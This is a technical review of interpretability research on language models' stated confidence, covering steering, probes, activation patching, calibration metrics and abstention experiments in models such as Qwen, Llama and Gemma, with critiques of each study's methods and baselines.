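None of the edits clearly does better than reporting the same confidence for every answer. On MMLU, the steered Qwen model did worse than it would have by reporting 50% every time. On NQOpen, Qwen's confidence probably still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Its ECE after steering was 0.103, and a miscalibration of that size adds at least 0.011 to the Brier score, so the model must have gained about as much from that separation.

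The unedited models scored no better than a model that always reports the same confidence, so the edits did not necessarily destroy a good signal. Before editing, Llama's ECE on NQOpen was 0.507 and its Brier score was 0.453. Always reporting the same confidence, 0.507 above its accuracy, would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.447.

These edits depend little on the individual answer, which is clearest under strong steering. At $\alpha$ = 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170. A model with 17% accuracy would get the same scores by reporting zero confidence in every answer, because both scores would then equal its accuracy. Even so, these scores look like a major improvement on the unedited model's.

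Mean ablation seems to have produced nearly the right constant for Llama on PopQA by luck. On NQOpen, the same procedure left an ECE of 0.245 for Llama and 0.374 for Qwen. In the larger Qwen model, it cut ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQOpen. Steering was more dependable because the researchers could adjust its strength. The best strength in each case was the one that brought confidence closest to accuracy on that dataset.

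Platt scaling, a standard correction that works only on the reported confidence, does the same thing more directly. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to answers already marked right or wrong:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}, \qquad s = \log \frac{c}{1-c}$$

The constant *b* can shift all confidence below 0.5, which temperature cannot do. Zhao and colleagues fitted the correction on half of the answers and tested it on the rest. In all four cases they compared, it left a lower ECE (0.008 to 0.036) than the best steering did (0.020 to 0.103).

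Zhao and colleagues say they did not aim to beat such methods, and that the fall in ECE is further causal evidence for the circuit. The fall is evidence that the components control the reported number, but it is not evidence of what they represent. Because the heads and MLP layers were edited together, it is also unclear how much the heads contributed. Report control fits these results best of the four accounts of a successful edit.

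### Letting a probe control the heads

Li and colleagues built their edit to treat answers differently. Where the layer-18 probe estimates a probability *p* that a "yes" would be wrong, the output *z* of each head in the next four layers becomes:

$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g - 1)s\bigr) z, \qquad s = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each head has its own learned coefficient *g*, which is the same for every answer. If *g* is 0.2 and the probe's estimate is 0.9, the head keeps 28% of its output. At an estimate of 0.6 it keeps 52%, and at 0.4 it keeps everything.

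The researchers used correctness labels twice, first to train the probe to distinguish wrong answers marked "yes" from right answers marked "yes", and then to learn the coefficients from the same two groups with the probe fixed. They trained the coefficients to push the logit gap between "yes" and "no" below a target for wrong answers and to keep at least 70% of the original gap for right ones. A further penalty kept each coefficient close to 1 unless changing it helped. In the main Qwen edit, 35 of the 128 coefficients ended up more than 0.5 away from 1.

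A fixed template of six tokens separates the answer from the "yes" or "no". The main edit is at the last of these tokens, just before the model writes its confidence, but Li and colleagues also tried editing at the earlier ones. In some of those tests, they restricted what the template tokens could attend to after the probe's layer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and place of the edit | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" | AUROC |
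|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unedited | – | – | 66.5% |
| Last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 90.3% |
| Tokens 1 to 5 together | 63.3% | 5.1% | 91.1% |
| Token 2 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
| Token 2, later layers see only the problem | 80.6% | 11.0% | 88.3% |
| Token 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| Gemma3-4B, unedited | – | – | 76.8% |
| Last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 81.7% |
| Tokens 1 to 5 together | 9.5% | 0.7% | 82.1% |

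Unlike the edits to the overconfidence circuit, this one greatly improves discrimination in Qwen. It harms more right answers than the percentages suggest, because Qwen gave more right answers than wrong ones. Qwen's ECE before the edit implies that roughly three quarters of its answers were right. Out of 100 confident answers, the main edit would then change about 21 wrong ones and about 8 right ones to "no".

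Editing token 3 lowered AUROC from 66.5% to 38.2%, so confidence now ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Yet the edit didn't change any wrong "yes" to "no", to the precision of the published figure. AUROC therefore needs careful interpretation, because small changes in the underlying probabilities can reorder the answers without changing what the model writes.

### What the probe contributes

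The formula shows how much of the selectivity could come from the probe. If the probe's estimate is below 0.5, the edit leaves the model unchanged, so every "yes" that the last-token edit turned into "no" must have had an estimate of at least 0.5. A rule that replaced "yes" with "no" at the same threshold, without editing any heads, would therefore do so for at least 82.2% of the wrong answers and at least 10.8% of the right ones.

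The probe could also act directly on the output. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 6 logits after both a wrong answer and a right one, and the probe's estimates are 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. Subtracting 10*s* from the lead brings it to −3 for the wrong answer and leaves it at 6 for the right one. The report changes only for the wrong answer, and no attention head takes part in the decision.

Li and colleagues do not report how the probe alone performs on the test problems. The most useful comparison would be between its AUROC there and the edited model's 90.3%. If the two were about equal, the heads would only be passing the probe's estimate to the confidence field. If the edited model did better, the later layers would be adding information, but it might just be the information already in the unedited confidence. A fair baseline would therefore combine the probe's estimate with the original gap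 between "yes" and "no". Only an advantage over this baseline would suggest that the edited heads contributed information of their own.

Several published results suggest that the edit's success depends mostly on how accurate the probe is. The method is less successful in Gemma, where the probes separate right answers from wrong ones less well at nearly every position and layer. In Qwen, the probe is visibly weaker at token 3 than at neighbouring tokens, and editing token 3 never works, whatever the later layers can attend to.

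The restricted-attention tests provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues edited token 2 and prevented the template tokens from attending to the reasoning and the answer after layer 18. Under this restriction, the edit changed 80.6% of the wrong reports and 11.0% of the right ones. The restriction alone changed only 1.0% of the wrong reports. The edited heads could not have evaluated the answer by attending to it again, so whatever distinguished wrong answers from right ones must already have been in the template's activations by layer 18, where the probe could detect it.

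These tests also show that the template tokens affect the confidence report through more than one route. An edit at token 5 changed 80.1% of the wrong reports, although it could reach the final position only through attention. At token 2, the same kind of edit had almost no effect until the researchers blocked attention to the reasoning and the answer, and they suggest that information from the full context normally dilutes the edit's effect.

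Ordinary steering is a weak comparison for this method. Li and colleagues took the direction from wrong answers marked "yes" to wrong answers marked "no" and added it after every answer, at strengths from 1 to 8. The best setting changed only 0.1% of the wrong reports in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma, too few to show whether heads are a better place to intervene. The steering also had no probe to control it, and because Qwen rarely wrote "no", its direction came from few examples. Steering controlled by the same probe, at strengths large enough to change the report, would separate the benefit of editing heads from the benefit of using the probe.

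### Available information and its use

The probe of Qwen's activations may have detected errors, or it may only have learned to recognize difficult types of mathematics. The model wrote one answer to each problem, so the results could look much the same either way. A test with several answers to each problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

The unedited model may not use this information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that linear probes could recover both a calibration signal and a stated-confidence signal from models' activations, but that the two were orthogonal. This would help explain how a model can report high confidence even when its activations indicate a likely error. But orthogonality is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the calibration signal, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands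 of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, and a later layer can read one direction and write to the other.

There is a similar gap between the answers a model's activations contain and the answers it writes. Ruscio and Thompson could decode the first token of the correct answer from a model's middle layers on a substantial fraction of the questions where its final layer favoured a wrong token. They then strengthened that token in the final activations to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this made it the top-ranked token in the majority of failures, although most of the full answers were still wrong. But the researchers had to specify the correct token, so the intervention's success does not show that the model could have selected it unaided. In the Qwen experiment, the correctness labels used to train the probe provide similar help.

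Li and colleagues describe their results as evidence of selective control and not as a complete explanation of stated confidence. They note that one cannot tell from the coefficients how individual heads encode or combine information about correctness.

To test whether the unedited model already uses what the probe reads, researchers could remove the probe's direction from the activations at layer 18, leave the heads alone, and measure whether the AUROC of the model's stated confidence changes from 66.5%. If it fell towards 50%, and removing random directions of the same size had no such effect, the model would have been using at least some of what the probe reads. If it stayed the same, the model's stated confidence would not depend on the information the probe found, and the head edit would have created that connection.

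## Whether stated confidence contains more than token probabilities

Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence seems to contain more than the probability of its answer tokens, which is all that a model reports on the first-order account. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities explained about 10% of the variation in the confidence Gemma stated about its trivia answers, while its activations just after the answer explained much more. They take this as evidence that Gemma evaluates how well an answer fits the question. The additional variation that the activations explain could also come from simpler sources, such as familiarity with a name or parts of the token distribution that the comparison left out.

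### Where Gemma forms its confidence

Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions and got 77.4% right. A second prompt then gave it the question, its answer, a newline, and a long instruction to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma named the class. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so at the newline the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. If the model computes its confidence only when asked, there should be no confidence signal at the newline to edit.

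The researchers computed a steering direction as the difference in Gemma's average activations between 25 questions it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers added this direction at a single position, scaled to 6% or 15% of the usual length of the activations there. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the ratings most in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after the newline had no effect.

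The patching experiment began by replacing the answer's input embeddings with averages from other questions, which lowered high ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activation at the newline alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it in the late layers, but this is weak evidence because the activation there leads directly to the output. Mean ablation of either position partly disrupted the ratings, again at earlier layers for the newline than for the colon.

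To follow the signal between positions, the researchers blocked attention from one position to another, 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed the digit on about 20% of questions, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed it on about 21%, around layers 30 to 36. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed it on only about 10%, no more than a control did.

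Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma gathers its confidence at the newline, stores it, and retrieves it when asked, and that the blocking experiments rule out computation on request. The results do rule out the final colon as the place where Gemma evaluates the answer, but in the longer prompt, over a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the newline and the colon. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% still changed. Some information about the answer therefore seems to travel through the instruction tokens, where Gemma could evaluate the answer after the request has begun.

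The edits probably did not work by damaging the model. The stronger steering moved activations at the newline slightly outside their natural range, although the paper describes all its edits as within it. The steered activations had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.992 to 0.994, while about 95% of pairs of ordinary activations have a similarity above 0.998. But steering the next token disturbed the activations there about as much and had no effect on the ratings.

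The newline also mattered on mathematics problems and MMLU. It mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B too, although steering was less effective there. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning first, patching and swapping activations at the newline changed the stated confidence, but ablating the newline did not. Probes found a similar confidence signal at the end of the written reasoning, and this signal may have served as a second copy.

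### Swapping confidence between questions

The newline might affect ratings because it carries the content of the answer, which the model evaluates at later tokens. To test this, the researchers swapped newline activations between questions. If the newline carried only content, an activation from any other question should cause confusion, whatever rating that question had received.

The experiment used 400 questions with high ratings and 400 draws from 221 questions with low ratings, matching donors to recipients on question and answer length. Inserting an activation from a low-rated question lowered a high rating, and inserting one from a high-rated question raised a low rating. These shifts were larger than those from donors whose rating matched the recipient's, even though the matching donors also came from a different question and answer. The effect peaked at layer 26.

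This is good evidence that the newline carries something that works the same way across questions, but it is less clear what. Highly rated questions are probably easier on average, with more familiar answers and more probable answer tokens. A swap would transfer any of these properties along with an evaluation of the answer. Swapping only between questions with similar token probabilities but different ratings would show whether the newline carries more than those probabilities.

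### How much the token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways and used linear regression to predict Gemma's stated confidence from these summaries. They used the midpoint of each confidence class as its numerical value. The table gives the share of variance that each summary explained on held-out questions.

| Summary of the answer's token log-probabilities | Share of variance in stated confidence explained |
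|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.101 |
| Mean | 0.084 |
| First token | 0.070 |
| Variance across tokens | 0.051 |
| Last token | 0.039 |
| Highest | 0.025 |
| All six together | 0.100 |

They then added the newline's activations to the regression and measured the gain:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max\left(0, \; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $R^2_{\text{base}}$ comes from a regression on the six summaries, and $R^2_{\text{both}}$ from a regression on the summaries and activations together. The gain was 0.38, so the full regression explained about 48% of the variance. This may understate what the activations contain, because a separate analysis with a different regression penalty explained about 75% of the variance from the newline's activations alone.

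However, the 0.38 comes from layer 40. Steering and patching at the newline worked best around layer 25, and the final colon seems to retrieve the signal by about layer 36. The probe may therefore be detecting some information at layer 40 that the model no longer uses. The researchers did find confidence information at other positions where editing had no effect.

The regressions also assume a linear relation between log-probability and stated confidence, which could understate the importance of token probabilities. Suppose a model gives one-token answers with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its stated confidence always equaled that probability, a linear regression on the log-probability would explain 75% of the variance in stated confidence. If its stated confidence were instead "high" whenever the probability exceeded 0.9 and "low" otherwise, the regression would explain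 only 10%, even though the token probability would still fully determine the stated confidence. This example is extreme, because Gemma used more than two levels of confidence, but a regression that allowed for curves and thresholds would be a fairer test.

Gemma's mean log-probability distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. More variation in stated confidence therefore does not mean more information about correctness.

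The two scores seem to complement each other, because their correlation is only 0.29. If both were normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.79. This rough estimate suggests that stated confidence contains some information about correctness that the mean log-probability lacks.

### What the remainder could be

All six summaries use only the probabilities of the tokens Gemma wrote and ignore how it distributed the remaining probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 on two questions, the other half might go to "Lyon" on the first question and to "It's Paris" on the second. The log-probability of "Paris" is the same, but only the first case involves doubt about the answer. A readout of the full distribution could distinguish the two cases without a separate evaluation. Adding semantic entropy and the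 entropy at each answer token to the regression would test for such a readout.

Kumaran and colleagues also tried to rule out a first-order readout by editing the colon just before the answer. The colon's final activation determines the probabilities of the first answer token, yet steering, patching and ablating the colon had no effect on the stated confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the newline could not have copied the finished probabilities at layers 21 to 25 anyway. In a transformer, a token at layer 25 can use earlier tokens' activations only from layer 24 or below, and the answer's probabilities do not exist until after the last layer. The newline could still estimate the probabilities from the information that produces them, and it could get this information from the answer tokens instead of the colon.

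The same colon is more useful for testing whether question difficulty explains stated confidence, because at that point the model has read the whole question but has not started its answer. A linear probe of the activations there explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline after the answer. Most of the signal therefore becomes available to a linear probe only after the answer, which question difficulty alone would not readily explain.

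Familiarity with the answer is harder to exclude. If the newline encoded that an answer was a famous name, this signal would appear only after the answer, would differ from the token probability, and would still predict correctness to some extent. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which is a reason for caution about calling such a signal an evaluation. A stronger test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for familiarity and token probability.

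### How a model can fail to report what it encodes

Miao and Ungar think the main problem is that a model's stated confidence fails to reflect information the model already has. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the second up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

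Orthogonal signals could produce poor confidence reports. Suppose the activation at the reporting position is $h = a u + c v$, where *u* and *v* are orthogonal unit vectors, *a* tracks the chance of being right, and *c* tracks the inclination to report high confidence. If the logit gap between high and low confidence is $v \cdot h$, this gap equals *c*, so changing *a* affects the report only if some earlier component has already used *a* to set *c*.

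A model can also report its confidence poorly even when the information reaches the output. Suppose "Almost certain" leads the next class by 5 logits by default, and the model's estimate of its accuracy can reduce that lead by at most 2. The probabilities of the two classes will vary with the estimate, but the model will write "Almost certain" every time. This could plausibly be happening in Magistral, which chose that class on about 92% of questions.

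Orthogonal probe directions do not by themselves show that either failure occurs, because the signals along them can still be correlated. Suppose two coordinates of the activations have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. If one probe reads only the first coordinate and the other reads only the second, their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.9.

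Because a single pair of directions could mislead, Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. The signals are therefore largely separate, though they may still be related. The highest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers and 0.40 in one. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between its stated confidence and the correctness of its answers. These correlations measure different things in different models, but a confidence report can evidently be useful even when it correlates only weakly with accuracy.

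The angle between the signals also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine similarity reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and −0.63 for one that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they took the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal must have come from the prompt's wording or the model's preparation for the task.

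Their steering experiment has a similar problem. They derived the direction by asking the same questions with 11 different instructions. One told the model to assume that it was probably wrong and to report a confidence below 20 on most problems, while another added no instruction at all. Comparing high and low reports within each question removes the effect of question difficulty, but the most obvious remaining difference between the reports is the instructions. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to give low numbers, in which case steering with it would be report control.

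Steering certainly controls the confidence the model reports. In Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, average stated confidence was 48.1% without steering, 17.8% at the strongest negative setting and 87.7% at the strongest positive one. These two settings added a vector 75% as long as the activations, compared with at most 15% in the main Gemma experiments. A disturbance this large needs to be compared with random vectors of the same length, which Miao and Ungar do not do.

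Using the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question cut expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. As with the probe that controlled Qwen's attention heads, this does not show that the unedited model makes the same connection.

### Hedging that disagrees with semantic entropy

Models also express confidence through their wording, without being asked for a number. Ji and colleagues computed a steering direction for hedging on each of three sets of trivia questions, using activations at the end of the question. The three directions were very similar in the middle and later layers. Adding a hedging direction at every token made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

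This hedging often disagrees with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. Across four models and three datasets, their correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.71. One was above its threshold and the other below on 7.5 to 50.8% of questions. Agreement was better in Llama 3.1 70B, where correlations were 0.49 to 0.71, than in the three smaller models.

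Some of the disagreement arises because consistent refusals have low semantic entropy. On PopQA, where the correlation was lowest, there were about 31% of questions that Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer in every sample. Confident answers whose meaning changes from sample to sample are more worrying, because sampling reveals uncertainty that the wording doesn't express.

The researchers next steered each uncertain answer by the gap between its semantic entropy and its hedging. On NQ-Open, this reduced the share of confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors reduced it only to 35.2%. On TriviaQA, steering reduced the share from 23.3% to 19.0%, but random vectors produced most of that reduction, lowering it to 20.1%. The direction clearly mattered on NQ-Open, but part of the benefit came from disturbing the model on answers that semantic entropy had identified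 as uncertain.

The direction also reflects differences between the questions used to find it. Questions that produce hedged answers are likely to be harder or to concern less familiar subjects, so the direction could encode difficulty or unfamiliarity as well as the choice of cautious words. Miao and Ungar avoid this problem by comparing reports within each question, but their instructions create the opposite problem. Using several answers to one question, all rated under the same instruction, would avoid both problems.

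### Uncertainty and recall in the same layers

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SCIURus* that uncertainty and factual recall largely depend on the same parts of the network. One might expect them to depend on different parts if models evaluate their answers separately. The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained a probe on the final layer's activations at the end of a question to predict the proportion of 32 sampled answers that would be correct. They used the probe's output as the model's uncertainty estimate, and the models did not state any confidence.

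In one test, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the question's subject, such as "Google Street View", with zeros. They then restored the original activations at one location at a time and compared how far two quantities recovered, the probability *m* of the correct first token and the probe's estimate *p*. If both depend on the same locations, they should recover in proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

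A location that restores half of the lost token probability should then restore half of the lost probe estimate. On 100 factual questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. In a second test, the researchers zeroed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. The change in the probe's estimate explained a median of only 33% of the variation in the change in accuracy, but it predicted that change better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

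Teplica and colleagues interpret this shared dependence on the same layers as introspection on the process of answering. But it would also arise if the probe used the familiarity of the subject or, like a first-order readout, the strength of the recalled fact. Zeroing an important early layer can also damage the model's language in general, which would affect almost anything a probe measured. A second probe for an unrelated property, such as the question's topic, would show how much of the shared dependence is specific to uncertainty.

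The first test also excluded questions where the correct token had a probability of 0.05 or less, because recovery would have been meaningless. This removed the clearest confident errors, where the model strongly preferred a wrong token. In those cases, a separate evaluation could conflict with the evidence that produced the answer. The researchers suggest that in some of these cases the probe may be tracking the computation behind the wrong answer.

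### Why the studies reach different conclusions

All four studies find signals related to uncertainty that a linear method can detect, but they measure different signals at different points.

| Study | Signal | Position of the activations | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Stated confidence | After the answer | Token log-probabilities | Activations explain a further 38% of the variance |
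| Miao and Ungar | Stated confidence | Before any answer | A probe for accuracy | Directions nearly orthogonal |
| Ji and colleagues | Hedging in the answer | End of the question | Semantic entropy | Correlation of 0.05 to 0.71 |
| Teplica and colleagues | A probe's estimate of accuracy | End of the question | Recall of the correct answer | Largely the same layers |

The results of Kumaran and colleagues and Teplica and colleagues may seem to conflict mostly because their interventions differ in how many tokens they affect. Zeroing a layer removes it at every token, while editing the newline changes the activations at only one. The same layers could retrieve a fact at the end of the question and evaluate the answer a few tokens later. Stated confidence could then depend on the layers that produce the answer but still come from a separate computation.

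Kumaran and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Miao and Ungar, who describe stated confidence as largely detached from accuracy. Timing probably matters, because a model judging its answer has more to go on than one predicting its success on a problem it has not yet tried. The models also differ. Gemma 3 27B is larger and instruction-tuned, while the figures for orthogonal directions come from a 7-billion-parameter base model. Measuring both signals in one model, before and after it answers, would show which difference matters more.

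None of these studies identifies individual attention heads that carry confidence. The Gemma edits replace or shift the whole activation at a position, and the blocking experiments cut the attention of every head in 12 layers at once. Kumaran and colleagues leave to future work the search for the heads that move the signal from the newline to the final colon. Their results narrow that search to roughly layers 30 to 36 when the prompt is short. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the newline to the colon had no effect, so removing a head that mattered with the short prompt might have no effect with the longer one.

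## Whether a changed confidence signal also changes decisions

A model that estimates its own reliability could use the estimate to decline a question or recheck a step in its reasoning. Changing the estimate should then change these decisions, but changing only the words the model uses to express confidence should not. Three recent studies changed something related to uncertainty and observed what models did next. None edited individual attention heads, but the same tests would apply to head edits.

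### Declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a separate study from the one on Gemma's stated confidence, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 factual questions twice. Each question had four numbered options, and the prompt asked for a single number. In the first round, the model had to pick one of the four. The researchers measured its token-probability confidence in that choice, after fitting a temperature on 1,000 other questions. In a separate pass, the model rated its answer using the ten confidence classes from the earlier study. The models could not decline to answer at this stage, so the option to decline could not have influenced either measure.

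In the second round, the model could also reply "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A "5" could therefore mean that the model was unsure or that it thought all four options were wrong.

The table shows how the models used this option. The last column estimates how often they would have been right on the questions they declined, assuming that they would otherwise have repeated their first-round answers. The accuracy on answered questions comes from the published response counts. (For Gemma and Qwen, the paper gives slightly higher figures, 60.5% and 73.1%, which do not match those counts.)

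| Model | Accuracy in first round | Questions declined | Accuracy when it answered | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 58.7% |

If the models had declined at random, the last two columns would be about equal. They differ by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the models declined somewhat selectively, but they would have answered about half or more of the declined questions correctly. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

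First-round confidence predicted which questions a model declined. For GPT-4o, the standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any feature of the question's wording. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply declining hard questions, because difficulty was measured by its own accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The evidence is weaker for the other models, because the main analysis used GPT-4o's difficulty scores for them too. Difficulty still helped predict Gemma's decisions after the analysis accounted for confidence.

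Stated confidence also helped predict when all four models would decline to answer, even though it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. In Gemma, stated confidence predicted declining better than token-probability confidence did, despite an AUROC for correctness of only 0.53. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a partly independent, second-order evaluation contributes to the decision. If so, this evaluation is often wrong. The results would also fit a tendency to be cautious about certain questions, whether or not the model knows the answers.

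Gemma's activations support this more cautious reading. Its activations just before it answered in the first round predicted well whether it would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures (AUROC 0.77). The researchers also trained a probe to predict correctness from the same activations, but the part of its output that the confidence measures did not explain predicted declining only at chance level. Much of what determined whether Gemma declined therefore seems to have been something other than its measured confidence or its chance of being right.

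Another experiment told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold, from 0 to 100%. Raising the threshold made them decline more often, and first-round confidence still predicted which questions they declined, so the decision depended on both the instruction and something specific to the question. The models did not follow the rule exactly. At a measured confidence of 80%, a model should switch from answering to declining when the threshold reaches 80%, but the fitted switching points were 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%.

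### What the steering changed

To test whether confidence causes declining, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma on 500 of the questions. They based the direction on the margin between the most likely real option and the option to decline:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3,4\}} C_i - C_5$$

Here $C_i$ is the calibrated probability of option *i*. The direction was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 large-margin questions and on 25 small-margin questions, all of which it had answered correctly. Besides differing in the probability of the best answer, the two groups differed in the probability of "5", which averaged 0.12 in the large-margin group and 0.27 in the small-margin group. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for or against declining.

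The researchers added this direction at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma writes its number, at up to 6% of the activations' usual length. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

A mediation analysis then divided this effect between two routes. Steering might change Gemma's confidence, represented by the change in the margin *m*, or it might change how readily Gemma declines at a given level of confidence. One unit of steering raised the margin by about 0.11, and each increase of 1 in the margin lowered the log-odds of declining by 5.15. The first route therefore contributed about −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The second route accounted for 26%.

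This analysis cannot distinguish an edit that changes Gemma's confidence from one that directly makes the option to decline more or less likely. Gemma always wrote the most likely number, so it declined exactly when the margin was negative. Any edit that changes the decision must therefore change the margin.

For example, suppose Gemma's logits are 2 for one real option, 0 for the other three, and 1.5 for "5". The leading option then has a probability of 0.50 and "5" has 0.30. Adding 1 to only the logit for "5" changes these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.54, so Gemma now declines. In the analysis, this would count as a shift of confidence away from the answer, although the edit did not change the logits of the four real options. Kumaran and colleagues also report that confidence in the best answer fell as confidence in declining rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence too,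 because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Comparing the real options only with one another would be more informative, because a direct push on "5" leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, while a loss of confidence in the answer should bring them closer together. The researchers made this comparison between the first two rounds and found that the relative probabilities changed more on questions the model later declined. The same comparison between steered and unsteered runs could rule out a pure push on "5", but not output-entropy control, which would also bring the options closer together.

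### Written doubt and internal monitoring

A model can also act on uncertainty that someone else has written into its text. Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, using mathematics problems and four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each reasoning step, a model wrote one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, then identified the first wrong step with access to a reference solution but not to these percentages. On 100 solutions with known errors, it found the exact step 85 times.

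The models' stated confidence hardly fell when they made errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell by that much at 4.1% of comparable sound steps, so the 8.7% figure overstates how well it noticed mistakes. When Theron compared steps at the same position in their solutions, the AUROC for telling wrong steps from sound ones was between 0.50 and 0.56.

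Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. As a positive control, he kept the model's own percentages and added a sentence beginning "Wait" saying the step contained an error. He ran each version with the ordinary instructions and again with an extra rule to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the solution was below 50%. Including further tests on correct steps, he collected 27,568 continuations. The table shows the results with the extra rule.

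| Model | Solved after 95% tag | Solved after 50% tag | Solved after 10% tag | Solved after "Wait" | Rechecked after 10% tag on a wrong step | Rechecked after 10% tag on a sound step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 39.1% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 23.9% | 32.5% | 33.6% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 14.2% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
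| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 24.0% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

A tag of 10% helped every model recover, and for three of them it worked almost as well as telling them about the error. Even without the extra rule, it raised recovery by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with a tag of 95%. The estimates for Phi-4 are less certain because they come from only 25 problems.

The tag determined whether the models rechecked a step. The last two columns show that they rechecked sound steps almost as often as wrong ones. When the step was sound, changing the tag from 95% to 10% with the extra rule reduced the share of Llama's solutions that stayed correct from 76.2% to 53.4%. Theron calculates that for such tags to improve Llama's accuracy, at least 59% of them would need to be placed on real errors.

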